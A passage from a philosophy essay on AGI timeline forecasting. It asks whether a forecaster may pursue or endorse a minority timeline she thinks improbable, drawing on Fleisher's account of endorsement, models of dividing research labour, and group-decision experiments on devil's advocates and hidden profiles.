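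Three cases can't show how common such disagreements are, and Lichtenstein accepts that the two groups also differed over how plausible sea-floor spreading was. Forecasters can separate disagreements about plausibility from disagreements about pursuit more easily than geologists could, because they state probabilities. If two forecasters give the same probability for AGI by 2036 but want to fund different studies, they disagree about pursuit. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely a software-only singularity is, but they could still agree on which measurements would be most useful to both.

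### Four tests for a minority timeline

A minority timeline is more worth working on if it is based on a distinct cause that would make AGI arrive earlier or later than most people expect. Geologists could investigate Wegener's hypothesis that continents move, but a forecaster who just feels that 2060 is about right gives her colleagues nothing to model or measure.

It should also lead to predictions that differ from the majority's within a year or two. Du Toit could test continental drift by checking rocks, without waiting for anyone to observe a continent moving. Forecasters especially need early results, because a study that ends after AGI arrives can't help them forecast it. The dissenter's study is weak on this point because it takes five years. To improve it, she and her colleagues could each predict now how much a research team will slow down in its first year without additional computing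 power.

If few people are working on a timeline, that is a reason to pursue it, because they are less likely to have found the easy results already. Even a popular timeline may have had little work done on it, as when hundreds of people borrow a date from a model that one person built. How much one more researcher would add is a separate calculation, which bears on whether she should defend the view as well as study it.

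The case for working on an improbable timeline is also stronger when the work takes little time and money. A month spent reanalysing published results needs much less justification than a year of experiments on expensive chips.

A distinct mechanism is nearly required, because without one there is nothing to pursue. The other three are matters of degree, and a timeline that does badly on one may make up for it on another.

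### Two models from 2026

Erdil's forecast is a good example of a long timeline based on a proposed mechanism. Erdil doubts that AI systems can keep improving AI research for long without more computing power. People can investigate whether this is true by studying how research works.

The forecast does less well on early predictions. Suppose a reader initially finds Erdil and Kokotajlo equally credible, and takes their probabilities for a software-only singularity within three years to be 15% and 55%. Three years without one would have a probability of 85% on Erdil's view and 45% on Kokotajlo's, so if that happens, the reader should give Erdil's view about 65%. If a singularity does occur, Erdil's view should fall to about 21%. Not seeing one would be fairly weak evidence, and would take three years to establish. To get stronger or earlier evidence, researchers would have to measure intermediate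 steps, such as how quickly algorithms improve when AI does more of the research but the computing budget stays the same.

The expert panel's median date was later than Erdil's, so late dates are not rare. But many people can expect a late date without anyone measuring the bottleneck that might cause it. Researchers could do some of this measurement cheaply by reanalysing old experiments. Large controlled experiments would be expensive, and the companies with the most computing power would be best placed to run them.

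The model that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used in August 2026 is a short-timeline counterpart, and their forecasts are well outside the middle of the expert panel's range. In the model, AI speeds up programming and then research, which produces better AI. The model can be tested much earlier. On Kokotajlo's setting, the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles every 5 months, so it should grow about fivefold in a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's survey figures suggest, it should grow about tenfold. Someone who expected it to double every two years would predict growth of only about 40% a year, and even a rough survey could distinguish that from fivefold growth.

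The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, by Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues, is unusually bold, and people should know by January 2028 whether it came true. But if companies deliberately slow down, a missed date will be weak evidence about whether the mechanism was right.

This model is less neglected, because its developers already publish regular updates. It also takes few resources to work on, and a sceptic can use it without believing in early dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model, but their 90% dates for an automated coder were 40 years apart, so research into which settings were right would be useful to both camps.

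Both models are worth pursuing by these tests. The short model's predictions are clearer, but forecasters can check the boldest of them just by waiting a year. A small, quick measurement of the computing bottleneck therefore looks like the better next step, provided that people keep updating the other model.

### Promise and probability

Even if the dissenter decides that the late date passes all four tests, her credence in it should stay at 45%. A grant for the study shouldn't raise it either, because a funder can think a study informative without thinking that AGI is far off. Duerr and Fischer deny that judging an idea worth pursuing confirms it. Lichtenstein describes a related distinction drawn by the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who thought that a theory's proven success in opening up new areas could be evidence for its truth, but that its untested promise could not. If the dissenter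 predicts a slowdown, observing one should make her more confident and its absence should make her less confident, however worthwhile the test was.

The tests are also useful only if some timelines fail them. Charles Sanders Peirce, whose ideas Duerr and Fischer build on, complained that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood" while checking each one takes time, energy and money. The test of neglect is particularly easy to abuse, because hardly anyone works on bad ideas, so they pass it too. Neglect should count in a timeline's favor only if the timeline already has a plausible mechanism.

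Suppose a tenth forecaster expects AGI in 2070 because new technologies usually take longer than enthusiasts think. Over the next two years, this view gives almost the same predictions as a forecast of 2050, so there is little to test. An eleventh thinks that AGI will need quantum computers and that progress on ordinary chips is about to stop. Her theory proposes a distinct mechanism and makes a prediction that can be tested soon, and almost nobody is working on it. But if she made the same prediction two years ago and progress continued, the theory has already failed its easiest test, and she needs to explain why the next two years should be different.

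If a community's need for alternatives in reserve were enough to justify funding, it would have to fund both of these forecasters and everyone else with a date to defend. Each of the nine could use a standard that lenient to justify the project she already preferred, so adopting it would not change how they divided up the work.

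## Endorsement: defending a view one thinks improbable

The dissenting forecaster could spend five years studying the computing shortage without arguing that AGI will come late. But a neglected theory may also need someone to argue for it, answer objections and stay with it after a bad result. Fleisher thinks a researcher can rationally do all this for a theory she considers probably false, and he calls her attitude endorsement.

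### Ellie and the moth

Fleisher's example is Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's brilliant colours warn predators that it is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. Nobody has done behavioural studies of signalling yet, and Ellie thinks the warning theory is more probable. But few entomologists are working on the signalling hypothesis, so she decides to work on it. She defends it in print and in discussion, sometimes asserts that it is true, and stays committed to it although most of her colleagues disagree. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

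On Fleisher's account, a researcher who endorses a claim:

1. is disposed to assert it, or to express her commitment to it in some other way;
2. takes herself to be obliged to defend it;
3. uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
4. plans her research partly around it;
5. is resiliently committed to it;
6. treats it as a live option, meaning that she doesn't know it is false;
7. aims, by endorsing it, to promote successful inquiry.

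The first five apply only within her field of research. Fleisher originally presented all seven as necessary, but writes in *A Defense of Endorsement* only that endorsers typically meet them. Using a claim as a premise is acceptance, and planning research around it is pursuit. Endorsement also involves advocating the claim and staying committed to it. People can accept some claims without endorsing them. For example, an engineer can design a bridge with Newton's mechanics, which physicists know to be false, without hoping that Newton will turn out to be right.

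A person should give up a belief when she has strong evidence against it, but she can lower her credence in a view and still endorse it. Fleisher, in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, applies this to Connie, an epistemologist who adopts conciliationism and then meets peers who reject it. Her own theory requires her to become less confident in it, and her credence falls below 0.5. She would have to drop conciliationism if commitment required belief, but Fleisher thinks she can go on defending it while philosophers look for better arguments. The dissenting forecaster can likewise keep defending the late date at a credence of 45%.

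### Reasons that are not evidence

Fleisher distinguishes intrinsic epistemic reasons, which are reasons to think that a claim is true, from extrinsic ones, which are reasons to think that endorsing the claim would help inquiry. If the dissenter found that research teams slowed down when they were short of chips, she would have an intrinsic reason for the late date. The fact that nobody else is studying the shortage is an extrinsic reason, and it doesn't make late AGI more likely. Fleisher's own example of an extrinsic reason is testability, which is useful in a theory even though many testable theories are false.

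Fleisher later renamed extrinsic reasons "inquisitive reasons" and divided them into two groups. Promise reasons concern the theory itself, as when chemists got ideas for research by picturing Dalton's atoms as billiard balls. Social reasons concern the state of the field, such as how few people are working on the theory. In his view, evidence and inquisitive reasons both bear on endorsement, but only evidence bears on belief. An evidentialist about belief can therefore accept his whole account.

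He still has to separate inquisitive reasons from ordinary practical ones. Suppose hungry researchers think badly, and endorsing theory A would mean working near a good sandwich shop. Endorsing A would then promote inquiry, but being near the shop hardly seems an epistemic reason to endorse it.

Fleisher answers with a comparison to chess. A player has a chess reason to castle if it makes him more likely to win, but not if it would only impress a friend who is watching, because impressing friends is not the aim of the game. A player might also move his rook across the board so that his opponent is intimidated by the tattoo on his arm and plays timidly. That would help him win, but by the standards of chess it is not a proper reason for a move. Similarly, by the standards of a research field, a researcher may choose a theory because few people are working on it, but not because choosing it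 would get him better lunches.

This answer is reasonable where a field has clear standards. Fleisher leaves open whether those standards come from convention or from the nature of the research. AGI forecasters have had little time to develop conventions, so the dissenter may be unable to tell whether a borderline reason counts, such as the extra attention that an unusual forecast attracts. Fleisher also suggests that Firth's atheist might rationally endorse theism to get a grant, but it is unclear which standard would allow the grant to count as a reason.

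### The decision rule

To weigh both kinds of reason together, Fleisher uses decision theory. A researcher should endorse whatever maximises expected inclusive epistemic utility, where "inclusive" means that the utility covers the good of inquiry as well as the truth of the claim. For a claim *a*, the expected value is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(S | she endorses *a*) × u(she endorses *a* in S)

where S ranges over the ways the world might be. She multiplies the probability of each state by the value of endorsing *a* in that state, and adds up the results. The probabilities are her ordinary credences. Extrinsic reasons enter only through the utilities, on which Fleisher places five constraints.

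He takes three of them from the philosopher Patrick Maher. First, endorsing a claim must be worth at least as much if the claim is true as if it is false. This is weak enough to allow for Ellie, because it doesn't require her to prefer a true claim to a false rival. Second, endorsing a more informative claim must be worth at least as much as endorsing a less informative one, unless the more informative claim is contradictory. Third, endorsing a claim must never be worth less than endorsing a contradiction.

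The constraint on information needs a limit before a forecaster can use it, because Fleisher's version holds in every state of the world. Endorsing "AGI will arrive on 3 May 2041" would then be worth at least as much as endorsing "AGI will arrive after 2036", even if AGI arrives in 2050 and only the second claim is true. It would make more sense to reward precision only when the precise claim is true.

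Fleisher adds the other two constraints. The first makes endorsing a claim more valuable the more the researcher's own work would contribute to the project. The second, inertia, makes endorsing a claim much more valuable once she has already endorsed it.

The contribution constraint comes from work on how scientists should divide their labour. If theory A is 80% likely to be true and theory B 20%, and everyone chooses the likelier theory, nobody works on B. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. The priority rule, which rewards only the first person to make a discovery, is especially efficient when later successes add little.

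Strevens describes each project by a success function *s*(*n*), the chance that it succeeds with *n* people working on it. One more person's marginal contribution is *s*(*n* + 1) − *s*(*n*). If scientists receive prestige in proportion to their marginal contributions, some will choose the less likely theory out of self-interest. Fleisher thinks a researcher who cares only about inquiry should have a reason to choose it too, so he includes the reward in her epistemic utility. Philip Kitcher had briefly considered a similar idea and dismissed it as "redefinition".

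Marginal contribution depends on anything that makes a researcher more productive, so Fleisher counts her access to equipment, her contacts and even her enthusiasm for a theory. But good lunches would also make her more productive, and he has to apply the field's standards again to explain why they allow enthusiasm to count but not lunches.

### Eight workers and one

Suppose the majority's model has a 55% chance of being right about 2036 and the dissenter's has a 45% chance. If a model is right, each person who works on it has an independent 50% chance of showing that it is right, so the chance that at least one of *n* workers succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The success function is therefore 0.55(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for the majority's model and 0.45(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for hers.

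With eight people on the majority's model, its chance of success is already 0.548 out of a possible 0.55. A ninth would add 0.55 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.001. The first person to work on the dissenting model adds 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.225, about 200 times as much. If all nine work on the majority's model, the group has a 55% chance of establishing the right answer. If the dissenter works on her own model instead, the chance is 77%. It is highest, at 95%, when five people work on the majority's model and four on hers, so three of her colleagues should join her, even though neither her credence nor theirs has changed.

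The result depends little on 55% and 45% being close. Even if the evidence supported 82% for the majority's model, she would add 0.09 by working on her own and only 0.0016 by working on theirs. With these success functions, she would do better to take up a neglected model with a 1% chance of being right than to become the ninth person working on one with a 99% chance.

That extreme result assumes that each worker has a 50% chance of success, so a ninth worker on the majority's model would add almost nothing. If each had a 5% chance, she would add 0.0225 to the group's chance of success by working on her own model and 0.018 by working on the majority's, which is nearly the same. Below about 2.5%, she would contribute more by joining the eight, because even eight people may have barely started on the likelier model when the problem is very hard.

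The calculation also assumes that all eight colleagues have worked on their model. But the 55% figure assumes that they copied a single forecast, so perhaps only one of them has. A second colleague working on it would then add 0.1375. The dissenter would still contribute more than that on her own side, but less than twice as much.

Returns do not always diminish. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2015), in *Scientific Collaboration*, show that under the priority rule small differences in efficiency can produce large differences in success, sometimes with increasing marginal returns. If the computing study needs two people to run the experiments, a lone dissenter adds nothing until someone joins her.

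Results also have to be reliable. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Strevens's defence of the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. The figures for the nine forecasters rest on a similar assumption, because they include no value for a second success on the same model. If forecasters often make mistakes, a ninth person who checked the work of the other eight could be worth far more than 0.001.

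Even if all the assumptions hold, the dissenter would add the same 0.225 by doing the study without defending her view. To justify endorsement as well as pursuit, Fleisher needs the dissenter's advocacy to contribute something. He cites De Cruz and De Smedt's case study of the dispute over small skeletons found on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some palaeoanthropologists think the skeletons belong to a separate human species, and others think they are modern humans with a hereditary condition. De Cruz and De Smedt argue that the dispute led scientists to gather new evidence, re-examine old assumptions and notice objections they would otherwise have missed. This is some evidence that having advocates on both sides helps, though one dispute can't show how large the benefit usually is.

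### When to stop

Fleisher includes inertia because evidence against a theory is sometimes misleading, and inquiry suffers if researchers abandon costly projects at the first setback. But he doesn't limit how large the extra utility can be or say when it ends.

Suppose the dissenter persuades seven of her colleagues, so that eight people work on her model and one on the other. With the same success functions, her work adds 0.0018 to her own model's chance of success. If she switched, she would add 0.1375 to the other model's chance, about 78 times as much. Suppose also that the utility of endorsing a model equals her marginal contribution to it, and that inertia multiplies this utility by 100 for the model she already endorses. The rule still favours staying, even though she took up the late date because it was neglected and the early date is now the neglected one.

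Requiring the claim to be a live option won't make her stop either, because she can't know that "no AGI by 2036" is false until AGI arrives. She could go on defending it at a credence of 1%.

The dissenter has some reasons to persist that require no special constraint. After three years she has data, software and skills that a newcomer lacks. These already raise her marginal contribution to her own project, so an inertia bonus for them would count them twice. A temporary bonus is easier to justify, because a researcher who reconsidered her project after every new paper would never finish anything. The dissenter could commit for a year at a time and write down in advance what would make her stop. She might stop, for example, if a research team with a fixed computing budget advanced almost as fast in that year as a team whose budget doubled.

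### Speculation and inclination

Other philosophers have proposed attitudes that let people hold a view when the evidence doesn't justify belief. In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg argues that nobody can justifiably believe their own side of a dispute that is long-standing, divides people into sizeable camps and involves many related questions. But they can regard their side as defensible and commit to defending it. He describes this attitude as a kind of speculation, in which a person thinks the view more likely than not but too uncertain to believe.

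At 45%, the dissenter is a little over five points below Goldberg's threshold. Goldberg admits in a footnote that someone might reasonably defend a "long shot". But he finds it slightly perverse to defend a view without thinking that it will eventually prove to be the better supported one, and the dissenter doesn't think that about the late date.

Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, points out that the threshold causes trouble when there are more than two options. If three moral theories are equally popular among one's peers, a conciliationist can hardly give any of them a credence of more than about a third. Barnett considers requiring only that the view be the most likely option, but notes that the answer then depends on how one divides up the options. Forecasters would meet this problem constantly. Suppose the dissenter gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 30% chance of arriving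 from 2031 to 2036, and a 45% chance of arriving later. The last of these three periods is the most likely, but if the first two are combined, arrival by 2036 is more likely still, at 55%.

Barnett also doubts that a person has to think a view is the most likely one in order to endorse it. Suppose a team of five votes on the answer to a logic problem. Vi is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, independently. If everyone defers to Vi, the team is right 90% of the time, but if they all vote for the answers they reached themselves, it is right about 93% of the time. A member who disagrees with Vi should therefore vote for her own answer, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

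Barnett concludes that philosophers should hold the views they are inclined towards when they set aside the evidence of other people's agreement and disagreement. Such a view is very close to a forecaster's independent impression. The dissenter's own model gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, so on Barnett's account she can sincerely hold the late view even though her all-things-considered credence in AGI by 2036 is 55%.

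A forecaster who defends a view she thinks improbable shouldn't always act on it. In one of Barnett's examples, 45 of 50 doctors think drug X works better, and Holly is one of the five who favour drug Y. The larger group has usually been right in the past. Holly should give her patients X, but she may well do research on Y. People also shouldn't set aside every reason to doubt themselves. Barnett thinks someone who knows she overvalues elegant theories may correct for it, because correcting a personal bias doesn't push everyone towards the same view. A forecaster who has repeatedly expected progress to come later than it did should likewise correct for that before she states her independent impression.

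The notion of inclination fits the dissenter better than it fits Ellie, who seems to find the warning theory more probable even on her own reading of the evidence. Fleisher's account covers both of them. It would also let one of the eight defend the late date after building a model that gave 90%, though that view would never have seemed right to him. Fleisher treats an inclination as one reason to endorse a view, because people are more motivated to work on what seems right to them. A researcher can still report her inclination separately when a group wants to pool its judgments.

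### Asserting what one doesn't believe

Ellie sometimes states flatly that the signalling theory is true. Critics of endorsement, including the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson, consider this insincere, since people normally take a speaker to believe what she asserts.

In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher replies that assertions have two roles in research. He imagines Gerry, a biologist who ran a DNA test on fossils and got result *x*. She argues that this result shows dogs were domesticated twice. Her colleagues can dispute her interpretation of the test and her conclusion, which she asserts in an advocacy role. But they have to be able to trust her report of the result, which she asserts in an evidential role. She needs strong grounds for that report, while rational endorsement is enough for the conclusion.

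He explains the debate that follows with a general theory of conversation, in which asserting something means proposing to add it to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. The claim is added unless someone objects, so a colleague who disagrees has to object, and in research she also has to give reasons. Both sides understand this, so they treat "dogs were domesticated twice" as a move in a debate and don't expect anyone to believe it on Gerry's word.

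Goldberg had already given a similar defence, based on Paul Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative. Someone who asks the way to the Empire State Building expects whoever answers to know where it is, but a philosopher who hears a controversial claim from a colleague expects only that the colleague can defend it. Fleisher objects that Goldberg sets one standard for a whole conversation, which would let Gerry be as relaxed about her test results as about her theory.

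On Fleisher's view, sincerity means not trying to deceive people or misrepresent oneself. Someone who says "Go home!" while secretly wanting the other person to stay is insincere, whatever he believes. Gerry is sincere if she has the attitude her listeners think she has.

Fleisher's real example is Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford who argued in print that dogs were domesticated twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that if he was being bold, it was "a 7 out of 10". The example shows that a scientist can advocate a theory while being open about his doubts, but not that scientists defend theories they think improbable. At seven out of ten, Larson thought his theory was probably true, and he would even pass Goldberg's test.

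Gerry would also sound absurd if she said, "Dogs were domesticated twice, but I don't believe it," although Fleisher's account seems to allow it. He replies that nobody could rationally believe that sentence about herself, so it sounds contradictory in any setting. Saying it would also weaken her advocacy, just as a defence lawyer would weaken her case by telling the court that her client was innocent but that she didn't believe it. This comparison is awkward for Fleisher because if Gerry persuades people less once they know she doesn't believe her theory, then part of her influence came from their assuming that she did. He expects this might change if researchers understood endorsement better.

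Jackson also complains that endorsement is spineless, as when a philosopher asserts a theory in a conference talk, then admits over drinks that she is only about 40% confident in it. Fleisher answers that defending a theory against the evidence can take courage. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, for example, risked their careers by pursuing the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when the consensus was that it was false. This answers the charge of cowardice well, and the philosopher is at least being honest when she admits her low confidence.

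Fleisher accepts that an assertion may reach people who don't know it was a move in a debate. He thinks the benefits of debate outweigh the occasional confusion, and that researchers should make clear which setting they are speaking in. Confusion is a bigger danger for forecasters, because their papers reach journalists and funders too. They can also avoid some of it by following his distinction between roles. When the dissenter states her probability, her colleagues may use it as evidence, so she is speaking in an evidential role and has to give the number she believes.

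### Keeping endorsement apart from belief

Fleisher wants people to base their bets and policy advice on their credences, and to let endorsement guide them only in research. Ellie, an imaginary researcher, does this easily, but Fleisher offers little evidence that most people could keep it up for years. He also allows that a person may both believe and endorse the same claim, which is harmless if she has the evidence to believe it. But years of defending the late date could make the dissenter more confident in it without giving her any new evidence.

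Soter accepts that a person who reasons from a claim for long enough may come to believe it. The risk is greater for an endorser, who also has to look for arguments on one side. Suppose the dissenter finds ten new arguments for the late date, and each seems to favour it by 1.1 to 1. If she treats them as independent evidence, her credence in the late date rises from 45% to 68%. But if she would have found ten such arguments whether or not AGI was going to arrive by 2036, finding them is not evidence about the date, and her credence should stay at 45%.

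Fleisher's dissertation, *Endorsement and inquiry* (2018), argues that researchers' credences are also compartmentalised by project. The dissenter's credence might then be 20% while she works on her model and 55% while she advises a funder, so telling her to bet on her credence isn't enough unless she knows which one to use. She should use the 55%, because it takes her colleagues' opinions into account.

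She can guard against drift by writing down that figure before she starts and recording the evidence for every later change. She could also ask one of the eight to spend as long looking for arguments for an early date as she has spent on a late one, and wait for his findings before revising her credence.

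## Whether the group's benefit depends on real believers

The dissenting forecaster could move her credence to 55% and spend five years defending the late date anyway. Lougheed doubts that the group would gain as much from this, because he expects people to stop defending a view sooner if they don't believe it. If he is right, the group loses something each time a dissenter follows her evidence. But if dissent works as well without belief, the nine can have its benefits without anyone holding a credence that the evidence doesn't support, and the case for staying at 20% loses its main premise. Psychologists have tested a similar question by comparing sincere dissenters with people who only pretend to disagree.

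### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against a group's view because someone has asked her to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, and in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) she describes an early experiment. Participants worked in groups of four on a case about compensation. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some groups the fourth member, B, agreed too. In others B argued for high compensation, and participants heard either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B used the same arguments in both cases. Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and noted which merely paraphrased what she had heard or read.

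*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. But none of the dissenters was sincere. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance and varied only what they told participants about the dissenter's motives, so any advantage of "authentic" dissent came from the listeners' belief that the dissenter was sincere.

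In the follow-up, the researchers also varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. Some knew she agreed with the assigned position, some knew she disagreed, and others didn't know. An authentic minority stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate. Even the advocate known to agree with her assigned position did worse, so the difference can't be due only to whether the speaker believes what she argues, or to whether her listeners know it. People also seem to discount an argument when they know someone assigned it.

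Nemeth's explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* is that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. Kraay quotes another explanation in *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, which is that people who have heard a devil's advocate may think they have now considered the alternatives and become even surer of their first opinion.

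Real disagreement also did better in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or split two to one, and had some groups use a devil's advocate. They then measured how much each group looked for information that supported the option it already favoured. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence played an important part in this effect, which suggests that groups with real disagreement searched more fairly because they were less sure of themselves. If so, the benefit came from people losing confidence when others disagreed with them, as conciliationists think they should.

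### Groups whose members hold different facts

The strongest evidence that real differences of opinion help comes from a problem that nobody could solve alone. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups, the researchers gave each student only three good and three bad points about C, and four good and two bad points about each rival. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know. In pretests, 87% of people who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw one student's share.

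The researchers asked each student for a preference before the discussion and used the answers to form the groups. When all three students preferred the same weaker candidate, 7% of groups chose C. That share rose to 26% when the students disagreed but nobody preferred C, and to 62% when one of the three preferred C. Groups that began with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that began in agreement, and mentioned 71% of the facts rather than 54%. Even mistaken dissenters helped, because the longer discussion brought out more facts about C.

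The successful groups also needed people to change their minds. Decisions had to be unanimous, so in the 12 groups that chose C although nobody had preferred it at first, all three members gave up their original choice. One member who held firm to the end would have prevented this. The groups benefited from their members having formed different opinions before they met. The nine forecasters can do the same by writing down their independent impressions before they compare forecasts. They could then revise freely and end up at 55% if the evidence supported that.

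Other researchers have had less success. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced this kind of experiment in 1985, found that 12% of groups with conflicting information chose the best option, compared with 24% of groups without it. As Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, the conflicting information produced the intended disagreement in at most 15 of 57 groups, so this was a weak test.

A later failure is harder to explain away. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations a similar task with three candidates. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate. The table compares the two experiments, leaving out groups in which two or more members preferred the best candidate from the start.

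| Preferences before the discussion | Students who chose the best candidate | Board members who chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 groups | 0 of 6 groups |
| Members disagreed and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 groups | 0 of 12 groups |
| One member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 groups | 2 of 16 groups |

The board members had only 15 minutes to decide, and nobody told them explicitly that their colleagues had different facts, while the students had no fixed time limit and knew that each of them held some unique information. Disagreement may help mostly when people suspect that a colleague knows something they don't. If so, the dissenter could help the group a lot just by telling the eight what her model includes that theirs leave out.

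### Arguing for an assigned side

If real disagreement works by bringing out facts, a group might get the same effect by assigning people positions to argue. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tried this in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* with 84 students in 28 groups. Each group made four decisions, three of which had hidden profiles. In half the groups, members took turns arguing for each option for three minutes at a time, whatever they thought of it.

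These groups mentioned 60% of the facts, compared with 53% in ordinary discussions, but did not make significantly better decisions. With 14 groups in each condition, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement. Across both conditions, groups got only 7% of the hidden-profile decisions right, and no group found the best option unless one of its members had already preferred it. In 74 of the 81 hidden-profile decisions where most or all members initially preferred the same option, the group chose it, so the extra facts the advocates brought out seem to have changed hardly anyone's mind.

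Coffeng and colleagues also gave some of the Dutch groups a procedure to follow. In most of these groups, each member drew a card assigning them a candidate to represent, and the others filled in a list of pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of the 21 without one, which was not a significant difference. However, the groups with a procedure thought they had weighed the pros and cons better. This fits the worry that going through the motions of a debate can reassure people without improving their decisions.

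Assigned advocates may be more useful where people already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that tended to keep investing in a losing option. Groups did this less when their members had different preferences and they also used a devil's advocate. Among the nine forecasters, for example, one of the eight could help the dissenter state her case even though he rejects it.

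### A role and a commitment

Kraay takes the results on devil's advocates to show that a group needs people who do more than entertain a view, for example by accepting it. That is plausible, but none of these experiments included anyone who had chosen to accept or endorse a view without believing it. The assigned advocates spent a few minutes arguing for a position they had not picked, and some switched sides twice during the discussion. But Ellie, the entomologist who endorses the signalling theory, chose it because she thinks it deserves more work. She will spend years on it, and Fleisher says an endorser wants her theory to turn out true.

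Nemeth describes something closer to this in an interview with Behavioral Scientist. She praises a company whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and then have to answer questions about them. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". Presumably the writers still think the stock is worth buying, so they are working hard to support a conclusion they don't believe. One anecdote can't show how well the method works, but it suggests that devil's advocates are weak partly because they usually make so little effort.

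The sincere dissenters in the experiments differed from the assigned ones in several ways at once. Their listeners thought they believed what they argued, and nobody had told them which side to take. In the studies where they were real people, they had also formed their opinions themselves. An endorser shares only some of these advantages. She has chosen her own side and knows the arguments well, but if she is open about her 55% credence, her colleagues may discount what she says. Nobody has measured by how much. If the discount is large, she could avoid it only by letting people think she believes the late date, and the group would then be relying on a false belief about her credence.

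### Wanting to be right

Hallsson and Kappel's case for real believers rests on motivated reasoning, the tendency to look harder for reasons that support what one already believes or wants to believe. Psychologists often study this with a puzzle in which four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. One has to turn over the E and the 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule, but most people don't turn over the 7.

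In 2002 Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan gave people versions of this puzzle in which the rule was unwelcome. In one version, it implied that the participant would die early. These people did far better than others because they wanted the rule to be false and so looked for something that would refute it. Wanting the rule to be false helped them, and a person can want something to be true even if she thinks it unlikely. The dissenter at 55% might have the same motivation if she had put three years into her study and would enjoy proving eight colleagues wrong.

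Groups also do much better than individuals on this puzzle. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of 32 people working alone solved it, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six. One reason may be that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues showed this in 2016 by showing participants their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument.

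The dissenter's eight colleagues would therefore examine her case critically even if she didn't believe it, as long as they disagreed with it themselves. Mercier and Sperber, whose theory of reasoning Kraay uses to support Elgin, say that a group solves problems more efficiently "if each individual looks mostly for arguments supporting a given solution". People can divide up the search this way without each believing the solution they argue for. But agreement among the nine about 2036 would be less reassuring than agreement on the card puzzle, where people can check the answer once someone explains it.

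People who argue for a view without conviction may become convinced of it. In a 2022 study of international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele reported that debaters became more favourable to the factual claims that supported their own side. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't remove the effect. A group could therefore get motivated reasoning from someone who began as a neutral advocate. But it would also get some of the overconfidence that the dissenter had hoped to avoid, so her written record of her 55% would be worth keeping even if she thought herself immune.

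### Simulated scientists

Philosophers of science have studied stubbornness with computer models, many of which use a bandit problem, in which each simulated scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods. One works slightly more often, but she doesn't know which. She uses whichever she thinks is better, shares her results and updates her opinion. If the better method happens to do badly early on, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

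In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman found that scientists avoided this mistake more often if they saw fewer of one another's results, or if they started with more extreme opinions. Either change kept some people working on the unpopular method for longer. Combining the two was harmful because the scientists then disagreed for too long.

In this model, an extreme opinion is one that takes a lot of evidence to change. Suppose two scientists both estimate that a method works 75% of the time. The open-minded one is as easy to move as someone who has seen 3 successes in 4 trials, and the stubborn one is as hard to move as someone who has seen 300 in 400. Both know a rival method works 60% of the time. If their favoured method really works half the time, the open-minded scientist's estimate will fall to 60% after about 6 more trials, and the stubborn one's after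 about 600.

The group learns much more about the method from 600 trials than from 6. But it would learn just as much if the open-minded scientist agreed to run 600 trials whatever she came to think of the method. Zollman's scientists can't make such an agreement, because in his model they always use the method they think is better. Their beliefs help the group only by determining what they work on.

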